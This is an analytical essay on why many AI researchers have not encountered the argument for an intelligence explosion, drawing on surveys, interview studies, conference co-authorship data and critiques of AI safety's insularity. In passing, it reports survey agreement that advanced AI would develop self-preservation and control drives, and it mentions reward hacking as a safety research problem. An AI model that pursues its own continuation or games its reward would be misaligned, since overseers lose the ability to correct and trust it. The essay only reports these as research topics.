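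Grace and colleagues' results have the same weakness. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question put the chance of extinction at 9%, while those who had thought little about it put it at 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that "people who think a lot may do so because they are concerned". They also report a much larger gap, but it is less reliable. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social effects of such machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If both figures were correct, about 58% of the two groups together would have given that answer, but only 38% of all respondents did. Another table shows the same median, 5%, for both groups.

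An experiment can separate cause from effect better than a correlation can, and Field included a small one. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- Stuart Russell's short explanation of why a very capable AI with slightly wrong goals could be dangerous
- an extract from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning about several new technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
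- an article from *Wired* about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as a comparison

Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern about AI rose slightly, but the change was too small to show that the passages had any effect. They liked Russell's passage best. Some were scornful of what they had read. One compared the reasoning to Kurzweil's forecasts, and another complained that the text extended a trend on a graph without considering that progress might level off. The second complaint is a version of the usual doubt about whether the gains would continue.

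The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage. Participants also read for less than five minutes, which makes the experiment a weak test.

Gates's interviews were a more intensive form of exposure, in which Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, asked for objections, and discussed them. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% of the participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This suggests that a conversation can do more than a short text. But there was no comparison group, the participants may have wanted to be polite, and a lasting effect on beliefs is not necessarily an increase in concern.

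The interviews are also some of the best evidence that ignorance is not the main obstacle. Gates asked people about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Those who had heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument than those who had not. Thirty people who had never heard of alignment found the argument valid when Gates explained it. Similarly, 51% of respondents in Field's survey agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the theory that predicts these drives.

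## Why have many AI practitioners not encountered the argument?

The surveys suggest that many AI researchers had not come across the main ideas of AI safety, but they do not explain why. People inside and outside the field have offered several explanations, which may all be partly true. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and from people describing their own communities, so it is uncertain how much each cause mattered.

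### A literature that grew up elsewhere

Machine learning researchers may have missed the argument because they had no reason to look where it appeared. Until 2014, its main texts were on blogs and mailing lists, in institute reports and in philosophical publications. Much of the later discussion was on LessWrong, a web forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, describes both as central platforms for certain communities but does not cover them. A researcher who started, as is usual, with a recent review would therefore have missed much of the subject.

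Anyone can read these forums, but it is harder to take part in the Alignment Forum. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, new members must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, even if they work on alignment for a living.

Machine learning researchers also rely on informal sources, so the argument's informal format cannot fully explain why many of them have not encountered it. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told the publication Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before attending. But researchers mostly hear about new work from people they already follow, and until recently few of those people discussed an intelligence explosion.

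In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how AI safety built its own network. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They found that it produces and spreads its ideas mainly through forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prizes.

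They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student interested in ethics. The student joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* there, and discovers the forums. After taking a job building language models, the student spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. Another student could take the same courses and get the same job without joining the group, and might never hear the argument.

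However, Ahmed and colleagues were explaining the community's influence rather than its obscurity. In the abstract of a 2025 talk at UC Santa Cruz, Ahmed asks how speculation about AGI went from a "niche thought experiment" to something policymakers and journalists treat as inevitable. The community's members had found jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and donors had given large sums to their projects. Some politicians may therefore have heard the argument before many computer scientists. The study describes people who joined the community, so it provides little direct evidence about those who did not.

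### Safety papers at the main conferences

AI safety researchers have published more at ordinary conferences in recent years. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, covering 2020 to 2025. They used 216 keywords and a language model to pick out papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, a separate field that studies present harms such as biased decisions. They found 6,442 such papers, by 20,690 authors.

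They then mapped who had written papers with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. They found that 83% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. A chain of no more than five collaborations linked only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

The fields are divided, but less sharply than the first figure suggests, since about half of these authors had work that matched keywords from both. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 53% when the labels are random, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network.

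The study cannot show how far AI safety is from machine learning as a whole, because its network includes only people who wrote about safety or ethics. Co-authorship is a poor measure of what people have read, and Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and forum posts, where much of the discussion of an intelligence explosion took place.

About 3,500 of the 102,329 papers, or 3.4%, matched at least one safety keyword and passed the second check. The yearly total for safety and ethics together rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Someone who regularly attended these conferences would probably have come across AI safety. But technical safety research is largely about problems such as reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to score well. A researcher could read dozens of papers on such problems without learning why anyone expects AI progress to accelerate.

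### Frontier labs and universities

Field and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about where researchers discuss the argument. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. They recruited them in three ways:

- Seven had written papers that came up in searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion".
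- Eight had taken part in relevant workshops at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, on subjects such as AI systems that write code or improve without human supervision.
- Ten came through other interviewees' recommendations or through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the remaining five worked for other companies or for non-profits.

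Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other risks worse, and 17 worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. At least 11 of the 20 who named the risk must therefore have also given such reasons.

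The largest difference was between frontier labs and universities. Everyone who worked at a frontier lab said they regularly discussed recursive improvement with colleagues, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. One lab researcher said that even colleagues who did not believe in AGI talked about it at work. Academics often said they had given such possibilities little thought, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers "even think about this problem".

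The interviewees also said that raising the subject in a university could harm a person's reputation or funding. Another PhD student said that people who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", though the same ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A professor said that academics treat criticism as a sign of knowledge, so a person who does not criticise seems not to know enough. The lab researcher who described discussions at work said that academics felt they could not talk about such things without losing funding.

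These remarks are plausible, but they come from three people, and the one about funding came from someone at a company. Field and colleagues do not report anyone losing a grant or a job. The professor who described the culture of criticism also saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, so at least one academic had resisted that culture.

Another reason for the gap, according to a former lab researcher, was that people at the labs had watched AI improve from the inside and had seen the objections of two and four years earlier turn out to be wrong. Interviewees also suggested that people who already believe in rapid progress may leave universities to join the labs, and that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, because nobody followed the same researchers as they moved between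 universities and labs.

The labs' discussions may also reach few people outside the labs. Transformer reports that around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Another said that the company demanded much less evidence for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks.

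The figure of 20 out of 25 does not represent AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues' recruitment left out almost everyone who had never heard of the subject. The 157 people who did not take part may also have cared less about it. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, so nobody checked whether another reader would have sorted them the same way. An AI model, Claude, sorted the answers for the charts. The study's most valuable finding is the contrast between workplaces, but even that is uncertain because it is based on only seven lab researchers and nine academics.

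### What conferences and courses reward

Academics also have practical reasons to work on something else. A young researcher's career depends heavily on conference papers, and NeurIPS (2025) accepted only about a quarter of submissions (5,290 of 21,575). Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly pass the job to ChatGPT. A paper with a new method and a higher test score is therefore a safer choice than one about what might happen after machines automate research. Until recently, the argument also gave students very little to measure.

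This obstacle has shrunk. In 2025, NeurIPS had a track for position papers, where researchers could publish an argument without an experiment. In 2026, an ICLR workshop gave researchers a place to present work on recursive self-improvement.

There is less evidence about courses. A lecturer with only one term could easily have left out the chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook that quotes Good. Students who were taught the argument could still have forgotten it, because people forget what they do not use, and hardly anyone building an image classifier in 2015 needed it for their work. Many of Field's respondents barely knew even terms from ordinary machine learning courses.

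### A field of newcomers

AI research has grown so quickly that most current researchers missed the earlier debates. About 3,850 people attended NeurIPS in 2015, and about 24,500 attended its main site in San Diego in 2025. The last column below shows the share of San Diego attendees who would also have attended in each earlier year if everyone from that year had come back.

| Year | Event in the argument's history | NeurIPS attendance | Largest possible share of the 2025 crowd |
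|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Chalmers's paper | 1,354 | 6% |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 2,581 | 11% |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico open letter | 3,852 | 16% |
| 2017 | Asilomar principles | 8,008 | 33% |
| 2023 | Extinction statement | 16,382 | 67% |

The true shares must be much lower, since many people leave the field or skip a year. Attendance is only a rough guide to the field's size, and Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) warns that online and hybrid meetings make years harder to compare. But those changes in format can't explain such large growth, particularly as the San Diego figure counts only in-person attendees.

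The field's growth explains why few researchers remember the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, but not why the others never learned about it afterwards. Physicists know about arguments from before they were born because teachers and textbooks passed them on. People who started a PhD in AI in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, did so when newspapers were carrying many warnings from Hinton and Bengio. That gave them an advantage over people who started in 2005, who might have heard no such warnings.

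The growth therefore mattered mainly because so few people could pass the argument on. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers working to make AI more capable. Both numbers are rough, but at anything like that ratio, a department with fifty machine learning researchers would probably have had no one who worked on alignment, let alone anyone who could explain the case for an intelligence explosion.

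### China and Europe

A few of the people Field and colleagues interviewed thought the argument was less popular outside the United States. A professor in China had written about an intelligence explosion on the Chinese social network Weibo, and found that people thought it was impossible or years away. The professor described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented", more interested in making money from AI than in AI taking over the world. Several interviewees described similar scepticism in Europe, particularly in Germany and the United Kingdom.

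Field and colleagues call these international comparisons speculative. The professor's story is also about people who heard the idea and did not believe it, rather than people who never encountered it. Countries may also be too large a unit of comparison. According to Transformer, AI safety researchers are most concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so a machine learning researcher in London may be more likely to meet a safety researcher than one in most American cities. By 2026, Chinese financial and technology news was also covering Hinton's views on an intelligence explosion.

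### Had researchers already dismissed it?

All these explanations assume that many researchers have not encountered the argument, but perhaps most have, and decided long ago that it was hype or science fiction. Some prominent critics know the surrounding ideas well. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls today's consumer language models "examples of brilliant marketing" for the claim that a much larger breakthrough is near. It also points to a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

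Researchers have made related criticisms at mainstream conferences. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argued at ICML, in *Position: Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, that the field should pursue several more specific goals. In an AAAI survey of 475 people, most of them academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

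However, these critics were rejecting a goal, a sales pitch and a route to AGI. A researcher could reject all three without ever having considered the claim that machines able to do AI research would make progress accelerate. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people mock the term "singularity", but this is weak evidence that those people know the argument, since they may have seen the word only in a headline.

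Most researchers do not appear to have examined the argument and dismissed it. If they had, they should know its vocabulary and consider the argument very unlikely to be right. But between 2022 and 2024, most did not know the related terms well, and most did not give the argument very low odds when AI Impacts described it to them. This test is imperfect, because people who thought the subject ridiculous may have ignored the invitation, as at least one well-known critic did.

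The poll about the meaning of AGI supports the same conclusion, because the people who did not know the term seemed confused rather than dismissive. *My hobby* explains that the poll began as a bet between its organiser and friends in the Bay Area about how much of a bubble they lived in. The organiser predicted that half of the people at NeurIPS would not know the term, and was not far off. The result surprised readers on X, which suggests that people inside the bubble had overestimated how far their ideas had spread.

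Dismissal probably did play a part, but at an earlier stage than in the rival account. A researcher who associates the whole subject with films and company publicity has no reason to open a technical report about it, and so rejects the topic without learning the argument.

### Did the community isolate itself?

Critics of the AI safety community think it is responsible for much of this. Transformer describes a "parallel universe" in which young researchers can find training, money and readers without leaving the community. Many of its organisations depend on donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest donor the article names, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Colleagues are often close friends or partners, and one researcher who was hiring said it was much easier to choose someone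 he already knew.

The article argues that this closeness allows a few ideas to dominate without enough scrutiny. For example, researchers who study language have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream conferences. A harsher critic writes in *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* that people who predict AGI soon seem intolerant of disagreement and their group feels more like a "niche subculture" than a scientific community.

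Members of the community reply that academics refused to listen. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who co-wrote the interview study, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the community "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion". On this account, people who worried about an intelligence explosion built their own institutions because the existing ones did not accept them.

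They also had reasons to prefer their own institutions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Forum readers can respond within hours. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger urged alignment researchers to make their work easier for academics to use. One forum member replied that writing for a machine learning conference could halve the amount of other work some people got done. The same member expected good ideas to spread gradually anyway, through academics such as Krueger or through machine learning researchers who became curious and learned the jargon.

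Krueger had also asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. According to Transformer, the three most common answers were that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and did not want to. Rejection by reviewers was not among these answers, which supports the critics, at least for 2023, when Krueger published them. By then conferences were accepting hundreds of safety papers a year, and people who had avoided academia when it was hostile may have continued to do so out of habit.

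The members have a better case for the earlier years. The 2009 AAAI panel read some of the literature and suggested reassuring the public. But the Singularity Institute had hardly tried to address computer scientists in their own journals. Each side could therefore cite the other's behaviour as a reason for its own. In *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger says that each community fails to understand and appreciate the other's perspective.

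The more seriously supporters took the possibility of an imminent intelligence explosion, the less reason they had to spread the argument through papers, courses and textbooks, which take at least a decade to persuade a profession. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might not want to stand around writing.

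Some members of the community tried to find out what would persuade their colleagues. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, they asked about 28 machine learning researchers to rate each of several short introductions. But better introductions may not be enough if writers keep assuming that readers share their interests. One reader who agreed with the journalist Ford's article on insularity complained that the community tends to offer outsiders either raw technical papers or calculations about billions of future lives.
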